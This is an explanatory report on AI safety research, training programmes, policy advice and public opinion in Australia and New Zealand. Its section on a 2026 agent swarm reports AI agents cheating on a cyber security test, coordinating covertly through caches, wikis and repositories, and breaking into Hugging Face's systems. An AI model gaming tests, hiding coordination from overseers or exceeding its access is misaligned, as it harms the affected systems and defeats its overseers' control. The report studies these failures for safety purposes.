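The explainer recommends combining models with different origins, adding human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous answers to unusual questions as a possible warning. These measures cost money and are less convenient than using one model. The case for paying is strongest where a failure could affect millions of people. Reid and colleagues warned that a government that adopts a single model everywhere exposes every department to the same flaw, even though this looks like the cautious choice because one model is easier to test.

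### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues proposed that organizations expose a group of agents to the real world gradually:

1. **Simulation.** The agents work together in simplified virtual scenarios, many times over, because the same agents can behave differently on each run.
2. **Sandbox.** The agents face realistic conditions but remain cut off from real systems.
3. **Pilot.** The organization uses them for real work on a small scale, with extra safety controls and closer human supervision.
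4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** Staff watch for known failures and have ways to discover new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the organization should find out why before it goes any further.

For the factory in the earlier example, engineers would first test how accurately the forecasting agent reads many kinds of chart. They would then put the false figure of 105K into a sandboxed copy of the system and measure how much money the later agents wasted. Finally, they would show the resulting plans to a human manager and time how long the manager took to trace the problem to that figure. To test theory of mind, they could have each agent predict what the others will do next and compare the predictions with what the others actually do.

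Simulations leave out much of what happens in real use, so Reid and colleagues suggested multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. For example, a rate of 2% and a factor of five would give an estimate of 10%. The factor is a matter of judgement, and the method doesn't work for failures that never appear in the simulation, since zero times any factor is still zero. The report recommends deliberately provoking rare failures, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent or cutting off communication. In pilots, the extra supervision may hide problems that emerge once the supervisors leave.

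The method covers how failures happen and how likely they are. It leaves each organization to decide how much harm the failures would do and whether to accept the risk. Reid and colleagues focused more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones because they thought most organizations' problems in 2025 came from unreliability. They admitted having little data on real failures but expected a conspicuous one soon.

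### The agent swarm of 2026

About a year later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the incident began when OpenAI's agents cheated on a cyber security test.

Gradient responded with an explainer, *When single AI agents become a swarm*, about this and similar incidents at AI companies. The agents were each meant to work alone, but they found one another and coordinated through whatever was available, including a software cache, a disused wiki and a shared code repository. In the largest case, according to a summary in Gradient's *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

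The incident partly fits the 2025 report. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that, in its written reasoning, cited "peers doing it" to justify continuing the attack, which looks like conformity bias. The incident also supports the report's main claim that safety tests on single agents aren't enough.

But Reid and colleagues assumed that an organization designs its agents to interact and can therefore map which ones communicate. OpenAI had not meant these agents to interact. Most of the report's failure modes also involve incompetence, while these agents were alarmingly competent. A company that followed the report's method could have classified its agents as working alone and skipped the tests that mattered most.

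Gradient's $270,000 federal grant pays for research on agents that interact across different organizations, a subject the 2025 report left out. In its newsletter, *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026), Gradient asked readers how an organization should govern agents when several models, suppliers and business units are involved, a question that had come up in conversations with a large financial company.

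### Practical guidance, and whether anyone uses it

In July 2025 the National AI Centre hired Gradient to help write guidance for businesses. The government published the result that October as *Guidance for AI Adoption*. It contains six practices for managing AI, a model AI policy, a tool for screening proposed uses and a template for a register of an organization's AI systems. Some of the templates were based on ones that Gradient had made for not-for-profits and tried out with three of them.

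Gradient also works with federal and state agencies on their own use of AI and contributes to the New South Wales government's AI Review Committee.

There is good evidence that the guidance has reached official channels. According to Gradient Institute, it is now the official AI advice on the government's website for businesses, and public vocational colleges use it in their teaching. Evidence that businesses follow it is much weaker. Gradient counts more than 27,000 "interactions" with its guidance materials, but this figure doesn't show whether businesses changed their practices. Gradient also reports that major Australian organizations have used the multi-agent report to set up governance checklists, but it doesn't name them.

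The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 refers to the multi-agent report, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, cites it in work on managing the risks of agents. Gradient points out that the Commonwealth Bank, which it has helped since 2021, came second among the world's banks in a 2025 ranking for responsible use of AI. A large bank could do well in such a ranking for many other reasons, so the result is weak evidence of Gradient's contribution. Neither the citations nor the ranking shows whether organizations that use the guidance have fewer AI failures.

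### Commissions compared with campaigns

A commission can involve a group in government work before there is anything public to comment on. Gradient helped write text that became official advice, and took part in three testing exercises with the international network of safety institutes. Gradient can tell officials in detail how an AI system fails and how to test it. But the client chooses the question, and it is awkward to argue in a technical report for a department that the department's policy is wrong.

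Campaigners choose their own subjects and can criticize a minister by name, as Greg Sadler did with Husic. They can also ask for things no department would commission, such as a treaty to cap the capability of AI systems. But this freedom gives officials less reason to treat their advice as neutral.

Commissioned income may discourage a group from embarrassing its client or studying problems that nobody will pay it to study. The risk grows as the relationship gets closer. Gradient is now also a delivery partner in the Buy Australian AI Partnership, which the minister Andrew Charlton launched, so it helps carry out his programme while advising the government on AI's risks.

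Gradient had held federal contracts for about three years when it criticized the department's 2023 paper. In September 2025, while it was working on the National AI Centre's guidance, it told the Productivity Commission that the commission's approach could suit ordinary technology but not advanced AI. It is somewhat reassuring that government money didn't stop Gradient from making these criticisms, though it may have chosen not to make others. Good Ancestors faces a similar pressure from donors who pay for work on catastrophic risk, since they would have less reason to keep giving if it concluded that the risk was small.

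## What AI safety research do Australian universities do?

Australian academics have studied quite different questions in AI safety. They can choose their questions more freely than a group like the Gradient Institute, which often works on commission. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, worked on a theory of how neural networks learn. Seth Lazar's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra studied whether language models can reason about right and wrong. Both men have since taken jobs with American organizations. At the University of Queensland, Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri catalogue the risks of AI and survey the public about them. CSIRO's Data61, a government agency that works with universities, studies how to build and test AI systems.

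### Measuring how simple a model is

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training data. Developers can watch the loss fall, but two networks with the same design can still learn different things. One may memorize its examples while another finds a general rule, and some may develop deceptive tendencies, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in its research agenda.

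Murfet's work uses singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to cover deep neural networks, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). The theory's main measure is the learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss low. If many settings work almost equally well, the coefficient is low and the model counts as simple in the theory.

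Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and the best setting is w = 0. If the loss is w², it stays at or below 0.0001 for w from −0.01 to 0.01, because 0.01² = 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, that range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1, because 0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

The coefficient describes how fast this range shrinks as the maximum loss, ε, gets smaller. The range is proportional to ε^(1/2) for w² and ε^(1/4) for w⁴, so their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range becomes 100 times narrower for w² but only 10 times narrower for w⁴.

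In ordinary statistical models, every parameter behaves like the w² case and adds 1/2, so the coefficient is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are different because many settings can give the same predictions. For example, if a network multiplies two parameters, a and b, and the best product is zero, then b can be anything when a is zero. With a loss of (ab)², the coefficient is 1/2, although two ordinary parameters would give 1. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) describes the coefficient as an effective count of parameters.

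### What the coefficient could reveal about training

A Bayesian learner starts with some belief in every possible setting and shifts towards the settings that fit the data. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, showed that after n examples the learner's preference depends mainly on this sum, where a lower total is better:

n × loss + coefficient × log n

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes complexity. Suppose a network can settle on a simple solution with a coefficient of 1/4 or a more complex one with a coefficient of 1/2 and a loss that is lower by 0.001. After 1,000 examples, the complex solution's advantage in fit is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, but its extra complexity penalty is 1/4 × log 1,000, or about 1.7, so the learner settles on the simple solution. After 10,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the extra penalty is only 2.3, so the learner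 settles on the complex one. Ignoring smaller terms, the switch comes at about 1,900 examples.

Researchers call such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Murfet hopes that similar switches occur in real networks when they learn something new. Timaeus, a nonprofit that set out to pursue his research agenda, looks for them by tracking networks throughout training. If a network began to acquire a dangerous behavior at an identifiable moment, developers could intervene then instead of searching for it in the finished model.

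Much of the experimental work has used small models. Murfet, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and others studied stages of development in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. ML Anthology's list of Murfet's publications, *Murfet, Daniel*, includes two other papers, on how a transformer's components specialize and how to interpret small language models. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that researchers outside Timaeus gave networks the extra task of modelling themselves and found that this lowered their coefficients. So the way a network is trained affects its coefficient, but this doesn't show that the coefficient can detect deception.

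The theory also doesn't match how companies train frontier models. It describes a Bayesian learner whose data always come from the same source, but companies don't train models by Bayesian updating, and they change the data between training stages. UK AISI still considers it an open question which measurements distinguish one phase of training from another, and suggests the learning coefficient as a candidate.

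Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether a change was good or bad. When Murfet and his co-founders launched Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, they similarly wrote that researchers might learn from the theory when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope to get that from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check unaided.

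In their paper, Troiani and Murfet try to strengthen the foundations by connecting the learning coefficient to the Solomonoff distribution, a theoretical ideal of prediction. This distribution gives a string of bits a probability by adding up the weights of all the computer programs whose output begins with that string. A program of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count more.

To make the connection, Troiani and Murfet constructed a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program picks a region of the possible parameter settings at random and divides it into finer and finer cells, using the centre of its current cell to generate each new piece of data. Its probability of producing a given string stays within a factor of about five of the exact Bayesian probability, however long the string is. Because the Solomonoff distribution includes this program, the coefficient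 appears in an upper limit on the length of description the data need. The limit may not be tight, since some unrelated program might describe the data more briefly. The result makes the coefficient a more principled measure of simplicity, but simple models can still be unsafe.

### Can language models notice what matters morally?

Lazar's group, MINT Lab, studies what it calls normative competence, the ability to recognize the reasons for and against an action and act on them. The lab believes no highly capable autonomous system should be trusted without it. Its members also write about who should control AI agents and how AI affects democracy.

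The group argues that a good score on most tests of moral reasoning can't show that a model would cope with a real situation. In real life, a moral agent first has to notice which facts matter. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. But most tests give the model a short dilemma whose writer has already removed the irrelevant facts.

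Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this argument with six language models. They began with 12 dilemmas from published research. For each one, the models and human volunteers had to:

1. identify the morally relevant features;
2. weigh their importance;
3. explain why they mattered;
4. reach an overall judgement;
5. say what further information would help.

The researchers then had 590 people compare pairs of answers without treating any verdict as correct. No model did significantly worse than the human volunteers on any of the five tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its advantage in identifying relevant features was modest, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers. But the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers to each dilemma, so the models were compared with better answers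 than a typical volunteer's.

The group then wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

The reversal supports the group's argument but doesn't prove it. The new scenarios contained distractions, but they were also unpublished, and the models might have seen the older dilemmas during training. Either difference could have lowered the scores. Other evidence suggests that distractions matter. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

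Zhu and Lazar nevertheless think sceptics, including Lazar's own group, have overstated the case against the models. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points a good answer should cover. Earlier researchers had asked models to discuss each dilemma and counted how many of the philosophers' points came up. Zhu and Lazar thought it was unfair to compare the models' essays with the philosophers' checklists, so they asked the models to write checklists too.

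Checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays covered 68% to 72%. In a closer comparison of 100 dilemmas, points found only in the lists from 11 models outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules, and that rewriting them raised the models' essay scores by 18 points on average.

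This is good evidence that the models know which considerations can matter, but weaker evidence that they can use this knowledge. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86% of the philosophers' points in its checklists, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but scored 18 points lower on its essays. The checklist task therefore doesn't seem to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that organizing considerations into a sound answer is a different skill from listing them.

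Their results also leave the original argument mostly intact, because MoReBench presents the model with dilemmas that have already been identified. An AI agent that handles a company's email would have to notice one customer's report of a dangerous fault among hundreds of routine complaints, and a checklist for a dilemma about dangerous faults wouldn't test that. But the models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing such problems.

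Part of the wider dispute is about what "competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that current models are morally competent in a strong sense, which would require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Ned Howells-Whitaker and Lazar define competence less demandingly, as the capacity to judge and restrain one's actions in light of many moral norms. They say that frontier models already show a good deal of it. The less demanding definition is more useful for safety, because a model that reliably restrains itself is safer whether or not it cares about anyone.

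### The AI Risk Repository

Noetel and Saeri have backgrounds in psychology. Their best-known contribution to AI safety is the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that other researchers have described. They made it with Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Noetel and Saeri also have affiliations. Other contributors included Emily Grundy, who now works for Good Ancestors, and two people from Harmony Intelligence, a company in Sydney.

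The team wanted to solve the problem of people using the same term for different AI risks. For example, "privacy risk" can mean that a chatbot reveals personal details from its training data or that a government uses AI to watch its citizens. A company that promises to deal with privacy risk may mean only one of these.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classified AI risks in general, leaving out those about a single industry or kind of risk. The search found 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them using software that learned which were likely to be relevant, and stopped when the software indicated that more screening would find little. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which the team kept 31.

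The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counted just over 1,600 risks from 65 documents. By March 2026, the database contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Experts had suggested 40 of the 74, so the selection partly reflects what people in contact with the team had read.

To sort the risks, the researchers took existing classifications and revised them until they fitted the data. They ended up with two. One groups risks by the kind of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains:

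| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment, hateful content |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False answers, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Propaganda, weapons, fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Concentrated power, job losses, energy use |
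| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks |

The other sorts them by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. If a chatbot accidentally reveals someone's medical history to another user, that falls under privacy and is an unintentional harm caused by an AI system after release. A terrorist using the same chatbot to plan an attack falls under misuse and is an intentional harm caused by a human after release.

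The documents attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to both. They placed 62% of risks after release and only 13% before it. The average document covered just eight of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting. Gradient studied this subject in 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face made it prominent in 2026.

These percentages reflect what people have written about AI risks, not how dangerous AI is. A risk listed in ten documents appears in the database ten times, and the database has no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. They also haven't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. The Repository is therefore useful as a checklist for finding gaps in a company's safety plan or a proposed law, but not for deciding which gap to close first.

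The MIT team has since used it in roughly this way with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they compared more than 1,000 governance documents with classifications of risks, industries and other subjects. Noetel and Saeri's public opinion research at Queensland has a more direct use in Australian politics, because advocates cite their surveys.

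### Data61 and the Sydney universities

Liming Zhu is the research director of Data61, which works on AI engineering, the study of how to build dependable systems around AI models. Evaluating a whole system is different from evaluating a model, because a system can be unsafe even when its model passes a test. For example, a model might refuse to reveal customers' details in a laboratory test, but a bank could connect it to a database without checking who was asking.

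Zhu, a government scientist, represented Australia on the expert advisory panel for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report is the main international review of the evidence on AI safety. Data61 also works with Australia's AI Safety Institute, including on joint tests with foreign institutes. Because Data61 is part of a government agency, it is closer to policymakers than a university group is, but less free to criticize them.

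The University of Sydney, where Gradient is based, hosted a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November and December 2025. Timaeus ran the programme with Monash University in Melbourne. The University of New South Wales (UNSW), also in Sydney, has an institute that covers AI research in general.

### Who pays, and who leaves

Nobody seems to publish a total for Australian public grants to AI safety research. Most of the visible grants come from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal funding agency. It gave Lazar a fellowship from 2022 to 2025, according to MINT Lab's *Curriculum Vitae*, and it funds ADM+S, the centre for research on automated decisions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) received funding from an ARC grant and from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, an overseas charity.

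Lazar's other funders include Google, OpenAI and the insurer IAG, according to MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar*. Google and OpenAI make some of the models his group evaluates, which is a reason to check its methods carefully. Kilov and colleagues published their code and the models' answers from the first experiment, which makes that checking easier.

The Australian Academy of Science, in its *Submission* to the Joint Select Committee, complained of a "significant lack of public investment" in AI research as a whole. It noted that Singapore's government would spend more than A$1.13 billion on public AI research by 2030, and asked for A$200 million a year for ten years for high-performance computing in Australia. The academy represents scientists who would benefit from this money, and faster computers wouldn't necessarily be used for safety research.

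But its submission also describes how foreign governments can prevent researchers from independently testing AI models, a problem that money alone can't solve. In June 2026, the United States briefly restricted the most advanced models to its own nationals, and Australian researchers lost access to them.

Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to become director of research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. He gave up tenure to do so. By September 2026 he was at Resolution, which he founded with colleagues from Timaeus and former members of UK AISI's alignment team. Its main office is in Berkeley, California, but some of its researchers work remotely from Melbourne.

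Lazar accepted a professorship at Johns Hopkins University's new School of Government and Policy in Washington, starting in the northern autumn of 2026, according to Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026). MINT Lab's website dates the lab's move to January 2025, probably by mistake, since Lazar's CV lists him at ANU until 2026. The website also still lists him as a professor at ANU. Noetel and Saeri were still at Queensland in March 2026, and the industry department listed Zhu at Data61 that June.

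Two departures are too few to show a trend, but they took away the leaders of two of the country's most distinctive research programmes. Resolution could also offer resources that an Australian university would struggle to match. It announced that it had started with a US$160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. That is comparable to what the academy requested for one year of computing for all Australian research. Resolution's founders argued that a large organization could afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models.

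Some of the expertise has stayed in Australia. Liam Carroll, who wrote his master's thesis under Murfet at Melbourne, now works at Gradient on tools that use singular learning theory to check the safety of AI systems. Timaeus pays part of his salary, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Resolution is unlikely to replace the training Carroll received at Melbourne, because its founders don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. They admit that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for beginners.

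## How do people get into AI safety work from Australia and New Zealand?

A programmer in Sydney or Auckland who wants to work on AI safety can go to a meetup, take an introductory course online and learn the technical skills at weekends. The next step is often a fellowship or job overseas, because the field has few employers in either country.

### Meetups, careers advice and a shared office

AI Safety Australia & New Zealand helps people enter the field. Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos ran it part-time, for less than ten hours a week between them, until Kyriacos made it his full-time job in May 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund, an overseas grantmaker, paid for his first year. In March 2025, with about two months of that money left, he asked for US$121,070 in a funding proposal, *AI Safety*, to continue for another year. About US$96,000 of this was for his salary. He wrote that without the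 money, volunteers would have to run the organization.

By January 2026 Kyriacos was directing TARA, a weekend course he had started there. TARA described him as a former leader of AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, which doesn't seem to have announced a successor. The organization kept its name and was still active in early 2026, when it helped PauseAI Australia host a careers event.

In Kyriacos's full-time year, the organization held monthly meetups in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Canberra, Auckland and Wellington. More than 350 people came over nine months, and marketing, food and drink cost $3,600 in total. In early 2025, *Bridge funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)* reported just over 50 attendees a month across five cities, or about ten in each. Kyriacos also credited the meetups with more than 700 new "connections", but that is two per participant and looks like an assumption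 rather than a count.

Sydney has the most to offer. The Sydney AI Safety Hub, a shared office at the University of Sydney, opened in March 2025 in the same complex as the Gradient Institute. It had eight desks and cost US$31,002 a year, after the university's business hub offered to cover half the running costs. Ryan Kidd, an Australian who helps run the MATS research fellowship, paid for the first two months. He thought the price was very low but worried that Sydney might not have enough strong researchers to fill the room.

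Melbourne and Brisbane have had their own chapters since before 2024. In New Zealand, the Christchurch AI Risk and Ethics Community gives its members a reading list and a petition asking the government to regulate AI.

Kyriacos also gave careers advice in about 45 calls over ten months and held a careers conference that drew more than 55 people. He ran online sessions where job seekers could question hiring managers from overseas organizations, but stopped because running them took too much of his time. The most concrete result he listed was that one candidate reached a work trial.

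### A technical course on Saturdays

The weekend course is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA). Its organizers wanted to fill a gap between introductory courses, which teach ideas through discussion, and fellowships like MATS, which expect hands-on experience. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a full-time course in London, fills the same gap, but few people with jobs or families in Australia can take it. TARA uses ARENA's teaching materials with permission.

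Kyriacos writes in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)* that applicants to the course need to be strong Python programmers and know some deep learning, linear algebra, probability and statistics. Forty-six people applied for the first course, in 2025. The organizers chose 21 from their written applications, without interviews. They included software engineers, students and academics.

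The groups met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from 1 March to 31 May, from 9:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. Each session began with a one-hour lecture. Participants then wrote code in pairs, with a new partner each week, while a teaching assistant helped online. They also studied for an average of almost three and a half hours during the week, so the course took about 11 hours a week. Some participants found that a partner with much more or less experience held them back.

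TARA's material covers transformers, methods for testing models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a network. Participants struggled most with a week on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Each Saturday covered about as much as one day of ARENA, so the whole ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. With three weeks set aside for projects, TARA had time for less than half of it and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

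For their final projects, some participants added tests to a public collection of AI evaluations or studied how well models understand their own abilities. One tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a language model using linear probes, which are simple tools for finding information inside a network. Zac Broeren used probes on a chess model and now manages TARA's technical programme.

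Each TARA participant paid an A$150 bond and got A$165 back for attending at least ten Saturdays and presenting a project. Nineteen of the 21 (90%) did both, according to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*.

Kidd paid for the course, which cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. The organizers acknowledge that the true cost was much higher, because the rooms were free and the figure excludes most of their own work, which they did as volunteers or under other grants. Paying teachers adds substantially to the cost of later courses. In August 2026, TARA offered them A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks, that comes to about A$14,600 per teacher, more than three-quarters of the amount spent on the entire 2025 course.

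TARA has since grown into a programme for the Asia-Pacific region. Kyriacos reported about 75 participants in six cities for the first course of 2026: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. The organizers hoped to add Auckland for the second course if enough strong candidates applied there.

### What the graduates' careers show

By mid-2026 the organizers had followed 15 of the 2025 graduates for a year. Nine of them (60%) had won a fellowship or found an AI safety job, according to *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*.

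The 60% figure leaves out six of the 21 people who started the course. If none of the six had found such a position, the share would be 43%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. Successful graduates have more reason to answer a follow-up survey, so the true share is probably below 60%. Before the course, Kyriacos aimed for more than half of participants to move into AI safety jobs within a year. The 60% includes fellowships, so it doesn't show whether the course met that target.

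It also doesn't show how much of this success was due to TARA. People who give up 14 Saturdays to study AI safety are already determined to work on it, and some would have found a position anyway. If, for example, six of the 15 would have done so, the course made the difference for three people, not nine.

The organizers had no comparison group, but they asked participants how likely they would have been to finish the ARENA curriculum alone. The average answer was 42%. This suggests that the Saturday sessions kept people going, but participants were guessing just after finishing a course they liked, and the question was about studying, not careers.

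Comparing participants with the 25 applicants whom the organizers turned down in 2025 could provide better evidence. If many of those applicants also entered the field, TARA probably mattered less than its results suggest. The comparison would still be biased in TARA's favour, because the organizers presumably chose the more promising applicants. They could avoid this bias by choosing randomly among borderline candidates and comparing only those, though with such small groups, chance would still have a large effect on the results.

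The advertisement for the 2026 TARA course also reports some results as better than they were. In the 2025 survey, participants rated how likely they were to recommend TARA at 9.43 out of 10 on average. In the advertisement, this seems to have become "94% of participants would recommend the program", which is a different claim. Fifteen of 19 graduates (79%) said they were more motivated to work in AI safety, but the advertisement gives 89%.

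Larger programmes have the same problem with evidence. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of survey answers from 123 former MATS fellows, warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. It also treats respondents' views on how much MATS helped as opinions, not measurements.

### Staying in Brisbane or going to London

In 2026, a software engineer in Brisbane could take TARA in her own city while keeping her full-time job. The course was free and took 14 Saturdays and some evenings. The organizers provided lunch, a place to study and computing power.

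A full-time employee in Australia who joined ARENA would have to live in London during the course. According to ARENA, the compulsory part of the mid-2026 course ran for four weeks, from 1 to 26 June, which would take all the annual leave she normally earns in a year. A MATS fellowship in Berkeley or London lasts longer, so she would probably have to take unpaid leave or resign.

In return, she would get more teaching and meet more people who could hire her. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, while TARA planned for one remote teacher to teach about 26 participants in two cities. ARENA takes place in an office shared with other AI safety groups, and its graduates have worked at the British government's institute and at METR, an American organization that tests AI models. TARA's organizers admit that they gave the 2025 graduates too little help with their next steps.

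TARA still looks like the better start for this engineer, because she can spend Saturdays in Brisbane finding out whether the work suits her before she resigns and moves to London. One 2025 graduate finished the course less interested in an AI safety career because the material was so hard. Someone who already does machine learning research would learn less from TARA and could apply directly to MATS.

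### The Australian AI Safety Forum

The Australian AI Safety Forum brings newcomers together with researchers, officials and companies. The first one took place at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November 2024, with a day of talks followed by a day of workshops. Its backers included the Gradient Institute, the university and the nonprofit Timaeus. According to the announcement, *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, priority would go to people who lived in Australia or had ties to it, including Australians working overseas.

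About 90 people attended. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor and one of the organizers, apologized to applicants who couldn't get a place, according to *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* in Journal of Cyber Policy. She told ADM+S, the research centre where she is an investigator, that the introductory talks were meant to give people from very different disciplines some common ground.

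The second forum took place at the university on 7 and 8 July 2026. The Australian AI Safety Institute says it sponsored the forum, while the organizers credited its parent department. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, gave a speech. A ticket cost A$595, according to the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026*. That is a lot for a student who also has to travel to Sydney, and the forum fell on two working days.

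A software engineer who went to the forum to learn about the field described its sessions in *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*. Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, presented an experiment in which an AI agent had to create a successor with a better character, and each successor had to do the same. After several rounds, traits such as warmth and assertiveness settled at fairly sensible levels.

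Lyptus had also measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For models released since 2024, this length had doubled about every six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed tasks that would take an expert about five hours. When the researchers let it retry the tasks it had failed with up to 25 times as much text to work with, it solved too many for them to measure its limit reliably. The targets were undefended, so the results don't show how well the model would do against a company's real defences.

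This work matters for careers because it didn't require a frontier developer in Australia. Several speakers argued that Australia should specialize in independent evaluation and in auditing the AI systems that companies use. That would give graduates of courses like TARA more jobs to apply for at home.

### The effects of distance

Remote work is a partial solution, but the hours are awkward. In January, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in London is 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Brisbane, and a 9-to-5 day in California overlaps with one in Brisbane for only two hours. For its second course of 2026, TARA looked for teachers who could work in Australian, New Zealand or Indian time zones.

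Travel is expensive even within the region. Kyriacos considered running TARA as a residential course but estimated that flights and housing would increase its budget five to ten times. He had planned to spend about US$600 on each of 25 participants, so a residential place would have cost roughly US$3,000 to US$6,000.

Local jobs are scarce. In early 2025, Kyriacos named the Gradient Institute, with about seven full-time staff, as one of Australia's two largest AI safety organizations. The government's new institute has since added some positions. *Join the founding team*, a call for applicants, listed openings for research scientists, engineers and risk specialists, with most applications due by 18 January 2026. But it was aimed at Australian citizens, which would exclude most New Zealanders. Cyber Daily reported that experts polled by Good Ancestors were excited about the institute but warned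 that bureaucracy could put off the best candidates.

The training depends on a few donors, many of them overseas. When his grant was about to run out, Kyriacos was waiting for funding decisions from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Kidd alone had paid for the first TARA course and the Sydney office's first months. He disclosed that he was also an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's organization. Kidd's knowledge of Australian researchers probably made him a better judge of these projects than most foreign donors, but it is risky for two of the community's main projects to rely on one person's judgement.

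Many people who do well may move overseas. MATS had accepted about 12 Australians by late 2024, around 4% of its alumni, according to Kidd's comments on the TARA proposal. He thought one point in TARA's favour was that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily and move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd earned his doctorate at the University of Queensland in Brisbane before helping to run MATS. Nelson Gardner-Challis, who helped organize the first TARA course, joined a research programme in London later that year.

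These are individual cases, and TARA's published results don't include the number of graduates who found work overseas. How much is lost when graduates leave also depends on the funder's aim. For a donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk worldwide, a graduate who joins a good team in London is a success, but the Australian government gains more if that person stays or eventually comes back. Charlton told the 2026 forum that the institute's staff included people who had worked at its British counterpart and at Google DeepMind, so experience gained overseas can still reach Australia.

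## What do surveys say the public thinks about AI risk and regulation?

Most Australians are wary of AI and want the government to regulate it. Pollsters with very different backers have found this, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Few people seem to treat AI as a leading political issue. These findings may not hold for New Zealand.

### Two surveys from the University of Queensland

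The University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The researchers drew them from a commercial survey panel, with quotas for gender, age and state, and used census data to adjust the results to match the adult population.

About nine in ten people thought a national government body should regulate AI, much as the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines. Eight in ten agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* found that two-thirds would have supported a six-month pause in AI development. About four in ten supported the development of AI, and three in ten opposed it.

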